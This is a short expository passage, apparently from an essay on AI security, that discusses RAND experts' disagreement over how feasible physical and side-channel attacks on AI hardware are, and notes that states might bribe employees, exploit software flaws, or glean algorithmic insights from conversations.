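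This doesn't show that states attack AI hardware with probes or lasers. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible physical and side-channel attacks are, especially for the two most capable classes of attacker. States can also bribe an employee or use an unknown software flaw, and they would presumably choose the method least likely to fail or attract attention. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that even a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of the ideas behind a model, and a competitor might value those ideas as much as the weights.
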